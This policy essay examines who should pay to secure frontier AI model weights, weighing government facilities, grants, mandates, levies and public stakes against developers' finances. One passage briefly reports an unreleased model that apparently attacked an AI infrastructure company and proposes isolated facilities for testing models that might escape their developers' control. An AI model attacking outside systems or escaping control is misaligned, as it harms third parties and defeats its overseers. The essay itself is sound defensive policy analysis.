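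Moving a model's weights to a secure facility cannot undo an earlier theft. Suppose that a foreign state has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights during training and a 20 percent chance afterwards, for a total risk of 28 percent. Moving the weights to a perfectly secure facility after training would cut the total risk to 10 percent. If the two chances were swapped, the same move would cut it from 28 percent to only 20 percent.

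The developer would also have to delete or secure every other copy of the weights. If it kept selling access to the model from its ordinary data centers, a thief could steal the weights there instead. A small facility therefore suits an unreleased model or a special version for the government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights in a small number of places during both training and use. For a leading model, that would require a secure site large enough for training.

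Even the full-scale plan might be too small for the largest training runs. The Electric Power Research Institute projects that a single run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030, according to IFP's 2026 report. At Paducah's prices, 4 gigawatts would cost about $222 billion before any extra security. Tens of billions of dollars might build a useful secure site for finished models, but probably not one big enough for those runs. No building could protect the methods that employees know from memory.

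A small facility could still be useful for testing. IFP suggests using one to test models that might escape their developers' control, citing an unreleased OpenAI model that had attacked Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company. Limiting a model's connections to the outside world would reduce this danger to the public, even if a foreign state had already stolen a copy of the model.

### The government as landlord and overseer

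Under IFP's plans, the government would own the secure building, use the models inside it and send its own hackers to test the defenses. These roles could conflict. An agency that relies on a model for military work might be reluctant to shut down the data center after a failed test, so it would help to have an agency that does not use the models do the inspections. A company that depends on the building might also find it hard to refuse unrelated demands, a danger that states faced when DHS attached immigration terms to security grants. A contract that limits the grounds for eviction would help protect the company.

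A government that provides land for AI data centers also takes on disputes with local communities. The Trump administration is using federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition to data centers, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). In a RAND workshop, 14 people from government and industry worked through a hypothetical conflict at a federally approved site. They found that local opposition, lawsuits and infrastructure disputes could grow into overlapping legal, political and security crises.

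Offering government sites could also favor a few firms, although competitive bidding can return some of the benefit to the public. If a site would save either of two equally capable developers $500 million, each should be willing to offer nearly that much in rent, computing or backup power. But few firms can finance a project the size of Paducah, and agencies consider more than price. The winner may be an investment firm that keeps the savings instead of passing them on to the AI company that rents its computers.

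If the operators of a government-owned secure facility admitted only the largest AI developers, smaller rivals might lose government contracts that required SL5 protection. The government could admit any developer whose model posed a serious enough risk and charge them all by the same formula. It would also need rules for donated hardware, because a chipmaker could give away $50 million of chips and gain a facility designed around its products. Federal law forbids agencies from giving special consideration to companies that donate money to government prize competitions, and the same rule could apply to companies that donate hardware to a secure facility.

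## Proposals to co-fund the protection of model weights

As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no grant, tax credit or budget line that pays AI developers to protect their model weights. A secure government facility could house a few models, but developers have to pay for any better protection in their own offices and data centers. The European Union and the United Kingdom both fund cybersecurity research, and some of that money may reach AI developers.

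Congress has mostly offered advice and set contract terms. The defense authorization law for fiscal year 2026 requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting AI systems from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. Following the guidance could be expensive for developers.

The law also sets security requirements for AI that the military buys. ARI, an advocacy group that pressed for the provision, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that these requirements create "market incentives" for suppliers to guard against threats such as model theft. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) lists continuous monitoring and incident reporting procedures among the practices the law calls for.

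A government can help pay for security by requiring it in a contract, because the supplier can raise its price to cover the cost. Suppose better security costs a developer $50 million a year and the military accounts for 5 percent of its sales. If the military pays its proportionate share, the developer recovers only $2.5 million a year. The developer may then protect only the copy of the model that it supplies to the military, and a thief could still steal the same weights from its other servers.

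Congress's February 2026 spending package includes $40 million for military technology projects with Australia and Britain, in fields that include AI, according to Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 was still unfinished and that lawmakers were pushing to add stricter controls on chip exports. The version the House passed in July would set up a program to track and fix flaws in the Defense Department's own AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Representative Latta's proposed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would let companies share information about AI security risks without breaking antitrust law, which would make joint work on security easier at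 almost no cost to taxpayers.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the U.S. government must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. This leaves open who should pay, because the government could also meet that responsibility by regulating developers.

### Protection for one company or for all of them

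Access controls, staff vetting and network monitoring protect the company that installs them, and its rivals cannot use them. A developer has a commercial reason to buy them even without a grant, so public money would probably replace much of what it would have spent itself, as investment subsidies did at large British manufacturers.

Every developer can use a security standard or a method of checking software once it exists, so even companies that want one may not pay for it. Suppose a laboratory for attacking AI hardware would cost $12 million a year and be worth $4 million a year to each of six developers. None would build it alone. Together they would gain $24 million a year, and an equal split would cost each only $2 million a year, but each would prefer to let the other five pay.

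The laboratory can largely prevent free-riding by refusing to test equipment for companies that do not contribute, but nobody can stop those companies from using a published standard. Public money is therefore more likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen when it pays for standards and open research than when it pays for a testing service that a group of rich companies could run for themselves.

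| What the money buys | Who can use it | Likely effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls, staff vetting and monitoring | One company | Mostly replaces planned spending |
| Testbeds (shared laboratories for trying out attacks) | The companies admitted | Adds testing if the companies cannot agree to share the cost |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Anyone who buys it | Brings forward products that have few early customers |
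| Methods for proving software correct | Anyone who reads the research | Mostly pays for new work |
| Common standards | Everyone | Costs little, but protects nothing until companies follow them |

Some items, such as staff vetting, fall between these groups. Vetting protects one company, but a thorough background check may need legal powers that only the government can grant. In his essay for IFP, Sella Nevo suggests that federal agencies design a screening process for AI staff, citing the nuclear industry as a precedent. The government could provide the checks and charge the company for each one.

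### The research in Nevo's plan

Besides government-owned data centers, Nevo proposes two to three years of research to prepare strong defenses that developers could adopt quickly if a model became important to national security. This would limit the burden on companies because they would not have to install everything at once, but the government could end up paying for excellent tools that no developer ever uses. Nevo gives no prices for the research, so the items can be compared only by how much they would add to security.

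The largest developers' software can run to billions of lines of code, too much for people to check by hand. Nevo wants the NSA to share its techniques for auditing code, and DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, to develop tools that rewrite insecure programs without changing what they do. DARPA would also fund formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification.

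A developer might pay to verify one critical program, such as the software that controls access to the model weights. It has much less reason to make the method easy enough for competitors without specialists to use, as Nevo asks DARPA to do, so public money would add most there. But a proof covers only what the specification describes, so it would not stop an employee from photographing a screen.

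DARPA and the National Science Foundation would work with AI and hardware companies on more secure chips and computer clusters. Projects would include keeping data encrypted in a chip's memory while the chip is using it, letting remote users confirm what code a machine is running, and addressing timing attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from how long a computation takes.

Most AI developers buy their chips from another company. If a developer paid for a safer chip, the chipmaker would soon sell it to the developer's rivals too. The chipmaker could spread the cost over all its customers, so a subsidy is hard to justify for a feature that many of them want. A subsidy is easier to justify for protection that only a handful of SL4 or SL5 sites would buy. Nevo wants the government to fund each technology until it has worked in realistic conditions, because many inventions never get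 from the laboratory into a product.

Two federal programs, SBIR and STTR, give research money to small firms. Nevo proposes using them to lower the cost of building ordinary hardware with anti-tamper features and with shielding that stops it from leaking information through its electrical or radio signals. An AI developer has little reason to finance a small supplier that will also serve its competitors, and the supplier may struggle to raise money while it has few customers. The Energy Department's experience suggests making many small first awards and few large second ones.

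American agencies have kept some anti-tamper methods to themselves. Companies cannot buy these methods, so releasing them would add protection that funding alone could not. The main drawback is the loss of secrecy. If the same methods protect weapons, foreign engineers could buy commercial equipment that uses them and practice defeating them. Licensing the methods only to vetted suppliers would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

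Nevo proposes that CISA or CAISI run laboratories where experts try to break into AI hardware. A single company's laboratory would sit idle for much of the year, and outsiders would have less reason to trust its findings about the company's own equipment. In its 2026 report, IFP proposes that a consortium of CAISI and industry coordinate hardware testbeds open to government, companies and nonprofits. These would be used for research on verifying how AI hardware is being used, but some of the equipment could probably also test defenses against theft. IFP also recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year and prizes funded by philanthropists.

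### What developers ask for and what they disclose

In their published requests, developers ask for access to the government more than for money. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) quotes AI companies asking President Trump to confront industrial espionage and to "streamline industry engagement with national security departments and agencies". CSET proposes that agencies share intelligence about attackers and what they have learned from running secure sites. Many of the measures it proposes would need no new law or budget.

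CSET also wants DARPA and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, to study secure model APIs, the connections through which customers' software sends requests to a model. A model in use is harder to protect than one in storage because it has to accept requests from millions of strangers and send answers back. If the government published a safe way to do this, every developer could use it.

Developers have published some of their security plans. Nevo complained that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had promised no specific measures for models with dangerous biological or chemical abilities. Those were the policies when he wrote, and developers revise them often. Mitch and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on different security standards, which makes their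 promises hard to compare.

None of the leading developers appears to publish what it spends on protecting its weights, so a grant agency would have to ask them for it.

Companies and nonprofits have also begun to produce shared goods without waiting for Congress. The SL5 Task Force brings together AI developers, chip suppliers, data center operators and security experts. It had about 40 people in May 2025, when its co-leader Thiergart (2025) wrote in *Security* that it aimed to make SL5 possible for American developers within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* now reports more than 50 participants. Thiergart and colleagues designed their 2026 standard so that later revisions could keep up with new threats and staff could still work productively. Another group, the Intelligence Security Lab, is developing highly secure computer clusters,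 according to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

This work weakens the case for paying a federal agency to write a standard from scratch. It does less to weaken the case for subsidizing hardware, because hardware costs far more to develop than a written standard.

### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues, writing for RAND, compared four ways to improve security at AI developers through rules and incentives. They first studied how the United States enforces security in fields such as nuclear power, electricity, health care and card payments. They counted seven sets of rules, although their list names eight. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

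| Approach | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Congress requires developers of high-risk models to meet them | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers must meet standards to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets rules for members and publishes who complies | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
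| Self-regulation with government help | Developers choose their own measures, and agencies offer expertise | Low | Low | Low |

In the last approach, the government would help set standards, share intelligence, and give developers more access to its hackers and staff-vetting programs. It would not need to pay the developers. Mitch and colleagues acknowledged the argument that many leading developers have the money and skill to protect themselves without help. They answered that competition may still stop companies from spending that money on security, and that binding government standards would reduce this problem.

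The ratings in the table are judgments. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on the security of regulated organizations to say which rules worked best, and they interviewed few current employees of AI developers. But their cases show how such rules can fail. The electricity industry's voluntary standards did not bind everyone until Congress gave them legal force in 2005. Some of the scanning tools used to certify businesses that handle card payments missed known weaknesses, so businesses with serious flaws passed.

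The proposals from RAND, CSET and Nevo have more in common than their split between cash and advice suggests. Most of Nevo's research money would go to agencies, universities and hardware makers, and neither he nor CSET proposes a grant for a developer's everyday security. The proposals differ mainly over how much new technology the government needs to buy.

A grant agreement could also make security commitments legally binding, unlike the voluntary promises developers make under self-regulation. It could require a company to install a defense, let government hackers test it and keep it running for several years. These requirements would cover only companies that accepted the money, so a developer with poor security could avoid them by not applying.

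### A sample grant

Suppose four developers want a device that limits how fast data can leave the servers holding their weights. If the weights fill one terabyte and the device lets out one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them all, or somewhat less if the thief can compress them. That gives security staff time to notice the theft. The service can keep running, because the same connection can still carry about 250,000 words or word fragments of answers every second.

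Designing and testing the device would cost $40 million, and it would be worth $6 million to each of the four developers. Their combined benefit of $24 million is too small for them to fund the project alone. With a 50 percent federal share, each developer would pay $5 million and gain $6 million, so all would agree. The public would pay $20 million for $40 million of new work, an additionality ratio of 2. If one developer had already planned to spend $10 million on a simpler version, the ratio would fall to 1.5.

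The project is worthwhile for society if it saves outsiders at least $16 million, the part of the cost that the developers' own benefit does not cover. Taxpayers as a group gain only if it saves outsiders more than $20 million. If a theft would do $10 billion of harm to the public, the device would have to lower the chance of a theft by 0.2 percentage points to save $20 million.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
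| Who can apply | At least three developers together, with or without a hardware supplier |
| Eligible | Hardware, verified software, testing and standards that any developer can use |
| Not eligible | Guards, office networks, routine monitoring, land, and anything the applicants had already budgeted |
| Federal share | 50 percent, or up to 75 percent for a small supplier that cannot raise its half |
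| Payment | $8 million for a working prototype, $8 million after it passes an attack test, and $4 million after a year in use |
| Access | The supplier must sell the device to every American developer on the same terms |
| Repayment | A developer that removes the device within five years repays part of its share |

The agency should pay nothing until all four developers have signed, so that none can hold back and let the others pay. Every applicant, including unsuccessful ones, would disclose its security budget for the past three years. The companies might also need an antitrust exemption like the one Latta proposed, since they are competitors planning a joint purchase.

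For the attack test, government hackers would receive an ordinary employee's login and try to copy out a dummy file the size of the real weights. The developer would pass if its staff stopped them before they had copied a tenth of the file. Copying that much would take about 28 hours at the device's top speed. The exercise would test the staff and the alarms as well as the device.

The grant agency should choose the testers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House under which each is to hire its own external auditor by December 31, 2026. Those auditors will monitor model safety, including whether models get into computer systems in unexpected ways. That may not cover theft by a spy, and an auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient.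 *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a draft bill, would have licensed outside bodies audit frontier developers. The agency could pick one of these bodies if the NSA could not spare enough hackers.

If the prototype worked but failed the attack test, the developers would keep the first $8 million and receive nothing more. Taking that money back would discourage companies from trying anything difficult. A false statement about costs or test results should lead to full repayment. A developer that removed the device after two of the five years would owe three-fifths of its $5 million share of the federal money, or $3 million.

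A $3 million repayment is a weak threat to a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The agency could also make the stronger threat of barring the company from future security grants and telling its government customers that the company had removed the protection.

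## Whether taxpayers should pay for security at rich AI companies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in about $184 million a day between July and September 2026. At that rate, it takes a little over five hours to bring in $40 million, the full price of the device in the sample grant. Its rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, brings in less and loses much more.

### What the companies can afford

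Anthropic's figures in the table come mostly from documents it filed before its initial public offering in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from unnamed people familiar with its finances. The 2026 figures for both companies are unaudited.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue at an annual rate | $68 billion | $50 billion |
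| Operating loss, July–September 2026 | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Cash | Gained $3.9 billion from operations in the first half of 2026 | Expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 |
| Latest fundraising | $107 billion, in November | $20 billion, not yet complete |
| Valuation | About $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion, if the fundraising succeeds |

*OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the quarterly revenues, and *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives the losses. The $68 billion is Anthropic's quarterly revenue multiplied by four. OpenAI reported the $50 billion in October, but that figure deserves some caution because it was $20 billion less than the one the company had given investors a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

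Anthropic's reported losses make it look far poorer than it is. Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). But $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion it lost in the first half was an accounting charge, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Anthropic had issued notes that can turn into shares, and as the company's value rose, it had to record a larger liability for them.

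The next table compares the cost of a secure facility with each company's annualized revenue. It uses the top of RAND's two ranges and, as before, an illustrative $30 billion for IFP's full-scale sites.

| Facility | Cost | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | $50 million | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Enterprise-scale version | $345 million | 0.5% | 0.7% |
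| Full-scale SL5 centers | $30 billion | 44% | 60% |

Either company could pay for the $345 million enterprise-scale version with a few days' revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expects to pay Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing from December 2026. The $345 million would cover three to four days of that bill.

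Anthropic could probably afford a full-scale site too. It had $131 billion on hand before its IPO, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*). The $30 billion is one and a half times what OpenAI is still trying to raise. OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

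### Why a company that can pay may choose not to

A company's wealth limits how much security it can buy, but even a rich company has no commercial reason to buy security that costs more than it saves.

How much a theft would cost a developer depends on what the thief does with the model. If a foreign state published the weights, customers could run the model without paying the developer. A theft that cut Anthropic's value by 1 percent would cost its shareholders $14 billion, so a $345 million facility would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a theft by about 2.5 percentage points. But if the state kept the stolen model for its own hackers, Anthropic might never lose a customer, so defending against that kind of theft is mostly an expense for shareholders.

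Anthropic has told investors that foreign states or its own staff might steal its technology, and that spies might apply for jobs under false names, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company that sells shares must disclose such risks but does not have to remove them.

Security can also slow development, and these companies value time more than money. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of leading developers who described security as lax because the companies did not want to slow progress. Thezvi reads the share documents as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. That position concerns the pace of AI, not the protection of weights, but a security measure that delayed a new model would face the same reluctance to slow down alone.

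Anthropic's founders have some freedom to spend more than profit requires. Asianet Newsable reports that an entity they control holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and has no claim on profits. A separate trust can elect most of the board. This arrangement does not require the founders to put any extra spending toward security.

### The case for paying

In his essay for IFP, Sella Nevo argues that the market fails here because a developer bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft. This is a good reason to make developers do more, but it does not settle who should pay, because a mandate would also achieve this at almost no cost to the treasury.

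Nevo also argues that a developer falls behind its rivals if it invests heavily in security and they don't. If tighter security reduced Anthropic's sales by 5 percent for a year, it would lose about $3.4 billion, ten times the price of the enterprise-scale facility. A grant for the building would therefore cover little of the loss. A rule that bound every developer would work better, since no American rival could gain by ignoring it.

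Chinese developers could still gain from strict security standards because they might not have to meet them, a danger that Mitch and colleagues raise. But a grant that required the same defenses would slow American developers just as much, so the objection applies to any security requirement, no matter who pays for it.

A third argument is that defending the country against foreign states is the government's job. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher come close to this argument when they call the security of leading developers a national security responsibility. Taxpayers pay for the air force, and the government doesn't bill the factories it protects. Yet the government already expects some private owners to guard themselves against foreign states. The cases Mitch and colleagues studied include nuclear power plants, which must meet federal security rules, and contractors that hold classified information.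 A contractor can often include the cost in what it charges the government, but it is guarding the government's secrets, whereas an AI developer owns the model weights it guards.

The last argument is that a deal might take effect sooner than a law. As part of a deal, a company might agree to let government hackers attack it every quarter, as Nevo describes, and to fix serious weaknesses quickly. The mandate that Mitch and colleagues describe would need a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department.

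Grants may not be faster, though, because Congress has to approve the money and port grants often took years to pay out. Instead of paying developers for access, agencies could offer the intelligence warnings and other help that developers want in exchange for it.

### The case against

The figures above support the argument that leading developers can pay for their own security, at least for everything short of full-scale SL5 sites. Mitch and colleagues also consider the claim that developers already have commercial and reputational reasons to protect what they own. This claim holds for ordinary thieves, who threaten the developer's business, but less well for a foreign state that would use a stolen model in secret.

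Another objection is that fairness requires a company that profits from a dangerous asset to pay to guard it, much as Farmer argued about chemical plants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so a handful of billionaires should not be the only ones to gain from it. On that view, a security grant would make the public pay to protect an asset it helped to create but does not own.

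However, taxpayers would benefit if the grant prevented a theft that would have harmed the public. That is a reason to split the cost of defenses that mainly protect people outside the company, but not to pay for defenses that a careful owner would buy anyway.

Subsidies can also reward delay, as two state utility commissions warned about FERC's incentive. An AI developer that expected a grant would have a reason to postpone its own spending. OpenAI has already asked the White House for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees", although it wanted them to expand industrial capacity, not to protect model weights. An agency could reduce the problem by announcing now that it will never pay for basic security controls. Paying only for spending above an earlier year's level would work less well at a company whose revenue grew by about 1,200 percent in a year, because its security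 budget would probably have grown anyway.

Subsidizing the leading AI companies may also make it harder for new companies to compete. *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs?*, an article in the investor newsletter Investing in AI, argues that if the government owned shares in leading labs, start-ups would face rivals with a powerful ally and easier access to federal land, energy permits and security contracts. A grant could have a similar but weaker effect. But strict mandates also favor large companies, so refusing to subsidize anyone does not necessarily protect small ones. Publishing the results of public research helps small companies more than withholding subsidies does.

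Other groups also have claims on the money. The $345 million facility would cost more than three and a half years of port grants at the 2026 level, and more than the $300 million that state and local associations asked the Senate for. The same sum would fund about 860 hospital grants of $400,000. Many of those hospitals, like rural water systems, cannot raise the money themselves.

Need alone is a poor guide to where a grant does most good. A better comparison is:

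outside harm avoided per public dollar = additionality ratio × outside harm avoided per extra dollar of security

Suppose an extra dollar of security prevents $20 of harm to outsiders at an AI developer and $5 at a poor hospital. If a grant to the developer has an additionality ratio of 0.1, because it mostly replaces planned spending, it prevents $2 of harm per public dollar. A hospital grant with a ratio of 1 prevents $5. But if the AI grant pays for work that nobody would otherwise have done, its ratio is also 1, and the grant prevents $20 of harm per public dollar.

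Nobody knows the real figures. Hospitals have suffered many attacks, while Mitch and colleagues found little precedent for an AI company's security failure causing great harm to society. A policymaker who thinks such a failure could be catastrophic will put the AI figure far above $20, and a skeptic may put it below $5.

### Three grants and what each would add

The additionality ratio depends heavily on what the grant buys, as three invented examples show.

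| Grant | Public cost | Developers' own spending without it | Developers' own spending with it | Extra total spending | Additionality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for access controls and monitoring | $100M | $300M | $200M | $0 | 0 |
| Half the cost of SL5 measures that no firm plans | $100M | $0 | $100M | $200M | 2 |
| Research that anyone can use | $40M | $0 | $50M | $90M | 2.25 |

The developer in the first row had already decided to spend $300 million on these controls. It uses the grant to pay for part of them and keeps $100 million of its own money, which it will probably spend on computing.

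In the second row, the SL5 measures cost $200 million and are worth $120 million to the developer, so it would pay half the cost but not all of it. If they were worth only $60 million to the developer, the federal share would have to reach 70 percent, or $140 million, and the ratio would fall to 1.43.

This result depends on the claim that no firm plans to buy the measures, which may stop being true if the SL5 Task Force meets its goal. If the developer would have bought the same measures two years later, the grant adds no spending in the long run and only provides the protection two years earlier. The earlier protection could still be worth $100 million if the models of that period were especially dangerous.

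In the third row, a federal agency pays $40 million for a new method of checking software, and five developers each spend $10 million to adopt it. If none of them adopted it, the ratio would still be 1, but the money would have protected nothing. The ratio could also fall below 1 if the developers or a charity would have paid for similar research anyway. That is less likely for a method everyone can copy than for a product one company can sell.

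The case for taxpayers funding ordinary controls is therefore weak. There is a strong case for funding open research, provided that someone makes sure developers use the results. The case for the matched grant for SL5 measures falls in between, and the grant is worth offering only if the agency can see the company's plans and enforce the grant's terms.

### Making the industry pay

A mandate is the most direct alternative. In the version Mitch and colleagues outline, developers would register their high-risk models, and the government would assign each one to a risk tier. The developer would submit a security plan for officials to approve and inspect. Audits and attacks by government testers would follow. A company that fell short would first have to correct the problem, and could then face penalties up to a suspension of its operations.

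Anthropic and OpenAI could both afford this. A $345 million facility would cost each of them less than 1 percent of a year's revenue. A start-up with revenue of $100 million could not afford to build one. The tiers would spare most small developers, but not one whose model was as dangerous as the leaders' models. Such a company has a better claim to a grant than Anthropic or OpenAI.

A mandate also cannot require a defense that nobody has invented. Some SL5 measures would first need public research, and a mandate could then require AI companies to use the results.

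Federal purchasing rules are easier to introduce than a law covering the whole industry, but they bind only companies that want to sell to the government. Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict rules could drive developers away. The threat of losing federal sales may also have little effect on a company growing as fast as Anthropic. It spent part of 2026 in a legal fight with the Defense Department, and its quarterly revenue still rose from $11 billion to $17 billion.

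An industry levy would answer the fairness objection and still fund shared work. Each developer would pay a small percentage of its revenue into a fund for standards, testing and research. The Senate's hospital bill would have used a similar fee to pay for oversight. At the annual rates above, a levy of 0.3 percent would raise about $204 million from Anthropic and $150 million from OpenAI. One year's levy from the two companies would pay for an enterprise-scale facility. The levy would also prevent any company from using research that only its rivals had paid for.

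The levy would need a fair base, because AI companies count revenue differently. Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies such as Amazon in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, according to the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a customer paid $100 for a model through a cloud company that kept $20, Anthropic might pay the levy on $100 and OpenAI on $80. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so the difference would be large. Charging the levy on what customers pay would remove this difference.

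A levy alone does not make anyone more secure, either. A developer might cut its own security research by the amount of the levy and argue that it has done its part.

### Shares as the price of support

The public could also take a stake in AI companies in return for its help. The 2026 debate about such stakes began with broader aims than security. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a government stake with President Trump in 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI.

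By June senior officials were debating where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted to use them to fund "Trump Accounts", while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund (Harvey, 2026, *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*). Sanders planned a bill that would have imposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the shares of the largest AI companies and given the government votes and board seats.

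OpenAI offered less when it discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, worth nearly $43 billion at its valuation at the time. Altman wanted every American AI developer to contribute the same share. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that none had said whether it would, and that the fund would probably need an act of Congress. Microsoft and Meta had shown little interest, and Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks. OpenAI and the government had set no terms when the negotiations became public.

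A 5 percent stake would be worth far more than the security help it paid for. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI now seeks, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, about 180 times the $345 million cost of the enterprise-scale facility. Shares equal to that cost would be roughly 0.03 percent of the company, and shares equal to the $30 billion cost of a full-scale site would be only 2.4 percent. People who want the public to own a large part of these companies need another justification, such as Sanders's argument about collective knowledge.

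Unlike a cash grant, a small stake would let taxpayers recover their money if the company prospers. But it would also make the government a part-owner of a business it is supposed to oversee. If the government held 5 percent of OpenAI and ordered it to withdraw a model after a failed security test, a 10 percent fall in the company's value would cost the public fund $6.25 billion. *Investing in AI* sees some benefit in ownership, since the government would share the company's interest in keeping the weights away from adversaries. The government hardly needs shares for that, because a theft would harm the country either way.

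Ownership could also make it harder for the government to let a company fail. The Decoder's article warns of this and draws a comparison to the bank bailouts of 2008. Altman has said that the government should not bail out AI companies, but a government with $62.5 billion at stake might want to.

The federal government can also take some control of a company without a share of its profits, as it did when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. It received a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as plant closures. A similar right over an AI developer could let officials stop it from removing an agreed security measure or moving its model weights to a less secure site. The government would not lose money as an investor by using the veto, because it would have no share of the profits. The steel companies accepted the golden share because they needed federal approval for the sale.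 An AI developer would need another reason to agree, such as access to federal land or to the government's security experts.
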